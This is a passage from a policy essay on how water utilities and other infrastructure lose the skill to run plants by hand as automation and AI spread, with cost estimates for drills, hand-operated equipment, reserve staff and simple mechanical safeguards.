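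Benkard treats experience as a stock that each finished aircraft adds to and that shrinks every month:

experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + aircraft finished last month

At that rate, 61% of the stock survives a year, and half of it is gone after 17 months. He also estimates that doubling the stock cuts the labour per aircraft by 35 to 40%. Together, these estimates imply that a factory that stopped for a year would need 36 to 43% more labour for its next aircraft.

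This loss is five times as fast as the 7.7% in the staffing model, for reasons that mostly don't apply to a waterworks. An unusual union contract let senior workers move into vacant posts or displace junior colleagues, so one opening could shift as many as ten people into jobs that were new to them. Some tasks also came up rarely. The data can't separate individual forgetting from turnover, and a study of another production line found no loss. But Benkard's figure includes the forgetting that a count of veterans leaves out, so a plant's ability probably falls faster than the share of its staff who once ran it by hand.

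MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if nuclear weapons designers stop working and train no successors, anyone who wants the weapons later will have to partly reinvent them. Designers depend on tacit knowledge, which is skill that can't be fully put into words or diagrams, much as a cyclist can't explain how to balance. This argument contradicts the common view that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented.

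Their evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the first American bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), a newspaper version of the argument, cites the sketch, measurements and detailed description that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union in 1945. Soviet designers still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American project.

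Part of the Soviet delay came from having to make plutonium in a country ruined by war, and neither country was recovering a skill it had once had. Washing a filter is far easier than designing a bomb, and thousands of people can teach it. The comparison supports a narrower point, that newcomers still have to learn by doing even when they have a detailed description.

The United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material in the W76 nuclear warhead. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by Congress's auditors, reports that when the National Nuclear Security Administration needed more Fogbank, it had few records of how it had made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the expert staff had retired or left, and the agency had dismantled the production plant except for a small pilot line. The agency identified the risk in 2000. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was ready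 a year late, and the agency spent $69 million on the Fogbank problems.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the same audit as evidence of bad management, not lost expertise. Both readings can be true, because the agency had lost the process and then failed to carry out its own plan for dealing with that. People, documents and equipment were all lost, so the case can't show how much keeping any one of them would have helped.

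The US Navy's return to celestial navigation is a closer parallel to a waterworks. A skilled navigator can fix a ship's position to within about 1.5 miles without electronics, using a sextant, a hand-held instrument that measures a star's angle above the horizon. According to AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, the academy cut its full course in 1998, as satellite navigation took over, and the Navy ended all such training in the fleet in 2006. Lessons for ships' navigators resumed in 2011. Arneson (2015) writes in *Charting a New Course* that the academy began teaching the subject again in the summer of 2015, in three hours of an existing course.

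The Navy could resume teaching celestial navigation with little effort because the Naval Academy still had its sextants, a standard textbook covered the method, and the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it, shared its materials. AP points out that three hours of theory doesn't make anyone skilled. One of the Naval Academy's instructors studied the stars for two weeks in 2004 before joining a cruiser, and never needed a sextant on board.

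The gaps of five years for navigators and about a decade for new officers therefore reflect how long the Navy took to reverse its decision. An individual officer needs perhaps weeks to learn the method, then practice at sea. A utility that still has its hand switches, a sound manual and a neighbour who can teach is in much the same position as the Navy, while one that has lost all of these is closer to the Fogbank plant.

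### Why neighbours and retirees can't rescue everyone

In a region with 100 plants like the smaller one above, each plant would have eight operators and need 17 to run by hand, so each one that lost its automation would need nine extra people. If every unaffected plant could lend one operator, the region could support ten failures at once, because the ten plants would need 90 extra people and the other 90 plants could supply them. An eleventh failure would leave the region short. If all 100 failed, they would need 900 extra people and no plant would have anyone to lend.

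The limit of a tenth depends on the invented numbers, but any region has some limit. The July 2026 attacks stayed far below it. A fault in a controller that most plants use could far exceed it, as could an order to disconnect sent to every utility in the same week.

The limit is lower than staff lists suggest because utilities share contractors. A former US cyber official told a conference that small utilities typically have one to three technical employees and rely heavily on contractors (MeriTalk, 2026). According to EPA, one contract operator may look after several utilities spread over long distances. If ten towns name the same contractor in their emergency plans, the plans can fail when two of the towns need that contractor at the same time.

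Borrowed operators also arrive without knowing the plant. Benkard's estimates imply that only about 70% of the experience gained on one version of an airliner carried over to another version built on the same line. Two waterworks may have more or less in common than that, but a visiting operator will need someone local to point out the plant's faults, such as a valve that sticks.

Retired operators know the plant, and some went back to help at Norsk Hydro. A plant that fails alone can call on its own retirees and those of neighbouring plants, but when many plants fail at once, it has only its own. If a third of a plant's eight operators retire over ten years and stay fit for shift work for ten years after that, about three retirees are available to fill nine missing places. Some will have moved away, and the plant may have changed its equipment since they left.

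Retirees who still have the skill also die. A retired Navy captain set up the Navigation Foundation in the early 1980s to keep in touch with people who had taught celestial navigation, in case the country had to train many navigators quickly. It had more than 500 members at its peak and disbanded in 2002 because, he told AP, "the old celestial navigators all passed away." The Navy stopped training its fleet in celestial navigation four years later.

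Nuclear weapons design reached a similar point while its experts were still working. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* quotes the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration as saying that the people who had taken a weapon from concept to fielding "could all be carried in one bus", and that most of them could have retired the next day.

### What AI changes

Conventional automation and AI replace different skills, so those skills decline separately, and the two declines are at very different stages. If a plant automated its valves and pumps in 1996 and no one hired since has run it by hand, about 9% of today's operators have done so. If a plant in 2026 installs a tool that recommends chemical doses, nearly all its staff will have chosen doses without one. At the same turnover rate, that share would fall to 45% by 2036.

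A plant that switches off only its AI needs someone on shift who can choose a dose, but not nine more people. The example plant, with eight operators, could put someone who once worked without AI on every shift until about 2034, and would on average have at least one such person on staff until about 2052. The loss of experienced people therefore sets the limit for running without AI, whereas running without any computers is limited first by a shortage of staff.

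AI could shorten these times. A utility that can't fill vacancies may use software to cover the work and then cut the posts. Software can also reach many plants within a year or two, whereas earlier automation usually arrived one plant at a time, with construction work. If most plants adopt similar tools at about the same time, they will lose manual skills together, and few neighbouring plants will be able to teach those skills. Nobody has yet published figures on how many water control rooms have adopted such tools since 2025, or on whether any have cut staff as a result, so the size of these effects is unknown.

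Some AI tools might slow the loss instead. Karl's company records an experienced operator's spoken explanation and attaches it to the pump or alarm it concerns, so a newcomer finds it when the alarm sounds. He asks utilities to start with one recurring alarm, have a second operator check the explanation, and see whether it helps a newer operator ask better questions. He offers no measurements, and as in the trials with students, the benefit may depend on how newcomers use the tool.

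A utility that cut its outside links would lose access to explanations stored on a vendor's servers, just when its staff would most need to know why someone chose the current tank level. Printed copies would remove most of that risk.

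## What keeping the ability would cost

A waterworks owner who wants to keep the ability to run it by hand has to pay for practice, equipment that people can operate, and enough staff. By a rough estimate for the United States, the staff cost more than sixty times as much as the practice. Some industries already pay for similar readiness, and their spending gives a rough idea of the cost.

### What other industries pay

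NESO pays British power stations to stay ready for a black start and recovers the money through its charges for balancing the grid. It forecast spending £10.2 million a month on this from February to July 2026. It later forecast £8 million a month for April and May and £6.4 million a month from June to September. At those rates, a year of readiness would cost between £77 million and £122 million.

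The payments are 2.5 to 4% of the £3,093 million that balancing cost in the year to March 2026, according to NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report Reported Metrics Annex* (2026). If British customers use about 250 terawatt-hours a year, the payments equal 0.4 to 0.6% of that year's average wholesale price of £81 per megawatt-hour. A household using 2,700 kilowatt-hours would pay between 80p and £1.30 a year towards them.

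The payments go more to machinery than to skill. They exclude the distribution companies' switching crews, the control room's training and much of the cost of telephones that work in a blackout, so being able to restart the grid costs more than the payments alone.

PJM, which runs the grid and the power market in thirteen US states and Washington, DC, paid power stations roughly $70 million a year in the early 2020s to be able to start without outside power. That was about 9 cents per megawatt-hour, or between 0.1 and 0.2% of the wholesale price. Britain pays several times as much per megawatt-hour for this service. PJM's system is about three times as large, which spreads the cost over more customers, and it doesn't have to meet Britain's deadline for restoring power.

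Nuclear operators practise much more than grid engineers. US rules require licensed operators to complete a requalification programme every two years and pass an operating test every year, largely on a simulator. Plants commonly employ five or six crews so that one can always be in training, which takes a fifth or a sixth of the operators' paid time. If a plant has 60 operators who each cost $200,000 a year, their training time costs $2 to 2.4 million a year, and instructors and the simulator might double that. For a plant that costs $250 million a year to run, requalification would account for 0.8 to 1.9% of the total.

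Airline pilots return to the simulator for a few days each year. Suppose a pilot costs $300,000 a year, works 180 days, spends four of them in recurrent training, and shares 16 hours of simulator time, at $600 an hour, with a colleague. The training then costs the airline about $11,500 per pilot, or 3.8% of the cost of employing one. If pilots make up a tenth of the airline's costs, recurrent training accounts for about 0.4% of the total. The pay and prices in the nuclear and airline examples are assumed, so the results indicate only rough size.

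### Three levels of readiness for American water operators

No comparable scheme exists for waterworks, but the cost of one can be estimated from the number of operators and their pay. The American Water Works Association's *AWWA Report Finds Rising Drinking Water Infrastructure Costs* (2026) gives the figure for the industry's capital spending. Several of the other inputs are guesses, which are marked in the table.

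| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Water and wastewater operators | 120,000 | Federal statistics, rounded |
| Median pay | $25.98 an hour | EPA |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | 40–60% on top, so $36–42 an hour in all | Typical of American employers |
| Preparing and supervising drills | From nothing extra to as much again as the operators' time | Guess |
| Hand-operated equipment | 1–3% of capital spending of $33.6 billion a year | American Water Works Association for the spending; the share is a guess |
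| Extra operators for running by hand | 60,000 to 120,000 | Upper figure from the manager at Concord, in New Hampshire Bulletin; lower figure a guess |

At the first level, every operator spends two eight-hour days a year running the plant by hand, a total of 1.92 million hours a year. At the second, utilities also keep hand switches, gauges, test kits and radios in working order, and buy new equipment that people can operate. At the third, they employ enough operators to run the plants by hand for weeks.

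The association's figures on affordability imply about 141 million households, whose average drinking-water bill was $429 in 2025.

| Level | Cost a year | Per household | Share of the average bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drill days | $70–160 million | $0.50–1.10 | 0.1–0.3% |
| Drills and maintained equipment | $0.4–1.2 billion | $3–8 | 0.7–1.9% |
| Drills, equipment and staff for weeks | $4.9–11.5 billion | $35–82 | 8–19% |

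The equipment figure is the least certain. Much of the industry's capital goes into buried pipes, which work the same way whether the pumps are run by hand or automatically, so 1 to 3% of total capital spending would be a larger share of spending on pumps, valves and controls. The figure also leaves out wastewater plants. An engineer could quickly improve it by pricing one refurbishment twice, with hand controls and without.

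The estimate from Concord, a single plant, affects the result more, because extra staff make up about nine-tenths of the cost at the third level. A town with a well and a tower would need fewer additional people, while a river plant might need more. The extra operators could also do useful work on ordinary days, so the true cost of keeping them is lower than their wages. The association puts capital needs at $90.2 billion a year, far more than utilities spend, and the extra staff could do some of the postponed maintenance.

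Two drill days a year is modest compared with the around forty training days a nuclear operator gets under the five- or six-crew arrangement. In laboratory studies, people's memory of procedures they don't use fades within months, so a utility would do better to split the two days into four half-days.

Keeping only the ability to run without AI would cost much less. If every operator in the country spent an hour a month choosing doses with the AI recommendations switched off, the time would cost $52 million to $60 million a year. Most of that wouldn't be extra spending, since the operators are already on shift and the plant needs its doses anyway. Only plants that have AI tools would need to do this.

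### What governments ask for, and who pays

CISA launched its version of CI Fortify on 5 May 2026, modelled on Australian advice from the year before. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their outside connections will be unreliable and intruders will already have some access to their control networks.

Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, sets out the steps for operators. An operator identifies the customers it can't cut off, such as hospitals or military bases, and sets a minimum level of service for them. It then identifies the control equipment needed to deliver that service and rewrites its plans to cover weeks to months of isolation. Staff should also practice replacing compromised equipment and switching to manual operation.

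A lower minimum level of service reduces the cost, because a utility that has to supply only part of its demand needs fewer people. Partial service suits power companies better than waterworks. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that energy and transport operators can choose to serve one customer before another, but that the water sector isn't designed to work that way.

CI Fortify is federal guidance and has no legal force. The law firm Crowell & Moring still expects regulators, insurers and courts to use it as a baseline for judging companies after an incident. The firm sells advice on this subject, but its argument is plausible because a utility that ignored federal guidance would have trouble justifying that decision to a jury.

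In their joint advice of 28 July 2026, CISA and its Australian and other partners recommend that vital control systems share no switches, routers or computers with other networks. The systems should also have their own file storage, backups, login servers and clocks, and generators that nobody can control from the office network. The agencies accept that complete isolation may be impossible for utilities with sites spread over a wide area, and suggest dedicated fibres or strong encryption for them.

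The agencies acknowledge that all this will take "time and resource investment" but give no figure. They tell operators to plan for an "extended period" of isolation without saying how long. Most of the spending would go on network equipment, which keeps the conventional automation running. It would do little to help a crew manage when the controllers themselves fail.

Neither document identifies a funding source. CISA offers free assessments and has begun a pilot. But its regional offices, which are to do much of the work, have lost staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations. The government has approved 329 hires to fill critical vacancies across the agency.

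American water utilities raise most of their money from customers, and federal help is shrinking. Water Online's *U.S. Federal Water Funding "Cliff" Masks Four Distinct Timelines* reports an estimate by the consultancy Bluefield Research that federal funding for water infrastructure will fall from $23.4 billion in fiscal 2026 to $8.6 billion in 2027. The American Water Works Association, an industry group making a case for federal loans, expects the average household bill to reach $685 by 2050 if utilities keep to their baseline spending, and $969 if customers alone have to close the investment gap. Utilities will have to fund hand switches and drills from the same limited money as pipes and treatment.

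Grants for resilience are small by comparison. EPA announced $11.75 million for ten projects to protect drinking water from cyberattacks and extreme weather. That would pay for between a fourteenth and a sixth of one year's drill days. The programme is for midsize and large systems, so a town the size of Braham couldn't apply.

Small towns also pay the most per household. If a set of hand controls and gauges costs $20,000 to fit, that is $29 per household in a town of 700 households and 20 cents in a city of 100,000. Britain avoids this problem with black starts by spreading the cost over every electricity customer. American towns mostly have to pay for their own readiness. Jackson Keane of Concord told New Hampshire Bulletin that voters would have to decide whether to pay for disconnecting completely.

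### The 2019 law on analogue and manual backups

After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, US Senator Angus King of Maine and several colleagues introduced a bill on hand-operated backups in 2016, and again in 2017 and 2019. Congress passed it in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act. *King Legislation Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks* (2019), published by King's office, says the bill would direct the Department of Energy to examine replacing some automated systems with "low-tech redundancies, like manual procedures controlled by human operators". An intruder would then have to physically touch the equipment to do any harm.

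The scheme was small and voluntary. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a report on the bill before it became law, describes a $10 million, two-year pilot in the national laboratories and a $1.5 million working group. The bill gave no agency new power to regulate. The $11.5 million total is about what British customers pay in five or six weeks to keep power stations ready for a black start. The Department of Energy had already spent more than $210 million on cybersecurity research for energy systems since 2010, according to testimony printed in the same report.

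The Department of Energy set up a task force of companies, laboratories and agencies to do the work. People from 35 organisations took part, according to *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022). They produced a searchable table of more than 75 security standards, a model layout for control networks at power companies, and descriptions of 20 kinds of weakness in control systems. They also wrote a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, which the department released in June 2022.

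Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* lists no trial of analogue devices or manual procedures among the results. The official description of the task had already dropped any mention of people or hand-operated equipment. The Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)* describes it as evaluating "technology and standards that isolate and defend industrial control systems". A laboratory may have run a trial without publishing it, since the bill exempted shared information from disclosure. But a utility deciding whether to keep its hand switches can't look up what the study found about them.

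One part of the original idea survived in cyber-informed engineering, where designers aim to build equipment so that an intruder who controls the software still can't cause the worst damage. A valve that physically limits the pressure does this, and also makes a utility less reliant on practised people.

### Cheaper substitutes for people

A simple device can often replace the most expensive part of manual operation, which is keeping somebody there at all hours. One round-the-clock post costs $318,000 to $363,000 a year at the pay assumed above. A float switch or separate level controller that starts the pump when the tank is low might cost $20,000 to install and last ten years, or $2,000 a year. Even at ten times that price, the device would cost about 6% as much as the post. A float switch also has no software or network connection, so an intruder can't reprogram it and a faulty update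 can't affect it.

It controls only one thing, though. It doesn't detect that the river has turned brown or that the chlorine has run out, and its float can stick without warning, so staff still have to visit and test it. For a well and a tower, a few such devices and a daily round may be enough for weeks. At a river plant, they would free the crew to concentrate on treatment.

Mechanical limits, such as valves that moderate pressure and local timers on pumps, make mistakes less harmful, whoever makes them. Corman, who recommends these devices, told New Hampshire Bulletin that they can cost less than cybersecurity protection. He works with utilities to install them and gave no prices, but the claim is plausible for a single valve compared with a security system that needs constant updating.

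A small chemical tank works on the same principle. The invented town of 1,700 people uses about 670 cubic metres of water a day, which at 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre takes about 11 litres of strong bleach. If the dosing pump draws from a 200-litre drum and sticks at full speed, it could put 24 kilograms of chlorine into the 300 cubic metres of water in the tower, or 80 milligrams per litre. If it draws from a tank that somebody refills each morning with 15 litres, the most it could add is

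15 litres × 120 grams per litre ÷ 300 cubic metres = 6 milligrams per litre.

That is above the US limit of 4 milligrams per litre, which applies to a yearly average, but it makes the water taste bad rather than poisoning people. The town's operator spends a few minutes on the task each morning and gets daily practice at measuring chlorine by hand.

Reserve crews would cost more than valves but far less than permanent staff. Suppose a country kept 12,000 reservists, enough to double the staff at one water plant in ten, and each trained for ten days a year at a particular plant. Their time would cost $35 to 40 million a year, compared with $0.9 to 1 billion to employ them full time. The reserve could come from retired operators, maintenance fitters and staff of nearby factories, many of whom already know how to work with pumps.

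The saving comes from assuming that nine plants in ten keep working. If an attack or a common fault stopped all of them, the reserve would run out at once, and some reservists' own employers would need them. A reserve big enough to double the staff everywhere would cost $350 million to $400 million a year in training time. That is still a small fraction of the cost of permanent staff, but it would require recruiting 120,000 people with a suitable background, and utilities already struggle to fill their existing posts.

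None of these substitutes suits a grid restart very well, because governors and relays already do the fast work and the hard part is judging which line to energise and how much load to add. Money would be better spent on simulator exercises and on tests in which a station powers an isolated section of the grid.

### Whether it is worth the money

NATS opposed paying for much larger manual capacity, arguing that a roomful of people typing flight plans would make mistakes. Opponents of manual running elsewhere make the same point, and they can add that every drill on live equipment creates chances for error that automation would have avoided. They are mostly right about normal running, when few people would prefer a water supply dosed by hand. In Washington, though, train drivers overran stations much less often than the automatic system did.

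In an emergency, however, a crew that works at half speed and wastes the first hour's water is still better than a stopped plant. The exception is a mistake that customers can't see, such as supplying contaminated water that looks clean or closing a breaker onto a line that somebody is repairing. For steps where such mistakes are possible, the crew should have a rule that stops the plant unless two people agree or an independent reading confirms that it is safe to continue. Managers can also choose drills in which mistakes do little harm, such as washing a filter and sending the water to waste.

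Isolation also brings risks, according to joint advice from CISA and its partners. Disconnected systems miss security updates, outside specialists can no longer monitor them, and staff carry data in and out on memory sticks that may be infected. A utility that disconnected permanently to avoid intruders would have to manage these risks every day.

Another objection is that keeping manual skill means giving up some of what automation and AI can save. For practice alone, the loss is small. It equals the share of time spent working by hand multiplied by the saving per hour. Washington's Metro cost 7% more per mile to run mostly by hand than mostly automatically. If drivers took over for one hour in twenty, operating costs would rise by about 0.35%, or less if some of the saving came from the higher speeds that Metro introduced at the same time. If an AI tool cut a plant's $200,000 chemical bill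 by a tenth, switching it off one day in twenty would lose $1,000 of the $20,000 saving. The result is different where the tool prevents harm instead of saving money, as it may in colonoscopy.

The objection is much harder to answer once a system has grown to depend on the machine's performance. Suppose a treatment plant can make 100 units of water a day under ordinary control and 120 with an AI controller, and the town grows until it needs 115. Staff may still be able to run the plant without AI, but the town would be short of water. To supply the town without AI, the utility would have to build the filters that the AI had let it avoid, which might cost as much as the AI saved. British air traffic control already depends on conventional software in this way, since staff can process less than a tenth of normal flight plans by hand.

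A utility can partly address this by planning for less than full service. People can stop watering gardens for a week, and a factory can shut. If the town in the example cut its use by 13%, it could manage without the AI controller. An owner can therefore decide how much demand it would be willing to cut before it commits to a plant size.

Whether the three levels of spending are worthwhile depends on how often they would prevent a loss of water and how bad the loss would be. If a day without tap water costs a household $100, two drill days would have to prevent one dry day for the average household every 90 to 200 years to justify their cost. Drills and equipment together would have to prevent one every 12 to 35 years, and full staffing would have to prevent one every 1 to 3 years.

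The attacks so far don't justify much spending on that basis. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026) reports that attacks in recent years forced dozens of American water utilities to take systems offline, work manually or suspend billing. The July attacks exposed about one system in 1,500. If a wave of that size came every year, and manual skill saved each affected system from a week without water, the average household would gain about 47 cents a year. That is slightly less than the cheapest drill days cost, and few of the July victims were in danger of losing a week's supply.

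The case for spending more rests on a kind of failure that has not yet happened. If there were a 1% chance each year of an event that left the whole country's plants unable to run automatically for ten days, the expected loss would be $10 per household per year. That is more than drills and equipment cost and much less than full staffing. But without extra people, drills and equipment would prevent only part of the loss. If they prevented a third, they would be worth about $3.30 per household per year, near the low end of their estimated cost. Simple standby controllers could considerably raise the share of the loss prevented, because they don't need staff on every shift.

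The $100 is probably too low for a long outage. New Hampshire Bulletin describes a crisis exercise at Dartmouth College in which doctors, emergency workers and others worked through a loss of water in two New Hampshire towns. An emergency physician who took part said that a hospital needs water to sterilise instruments, fight fires and control temperature. Without it, staff might turn away emergency patients and postpone operations. If the cost averaged $500 a household a day over ten days, the expected loss would be $50 a year, enough to justify full staffing at the lower end of its cost range.

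The hospital's losses also don't appear in the waterworks' accounts. A utility that compares the cost of drills with only its own lost sales will spend too little, because most of the harm falls on its customers. NATS faced a similar choice over whether to hire 200 more staff to type flight plans, at £10.75 million a year. Counting the losses of airlines and passengers, the staff would have been worth their pay if they had wholly prevented one day like the 2023 failure every seven to nine years. Typing at 80% of the normal rate would have prevented only part of the disruption, so the review panel's decision not to ask for them looks reasonable even with those losses included.
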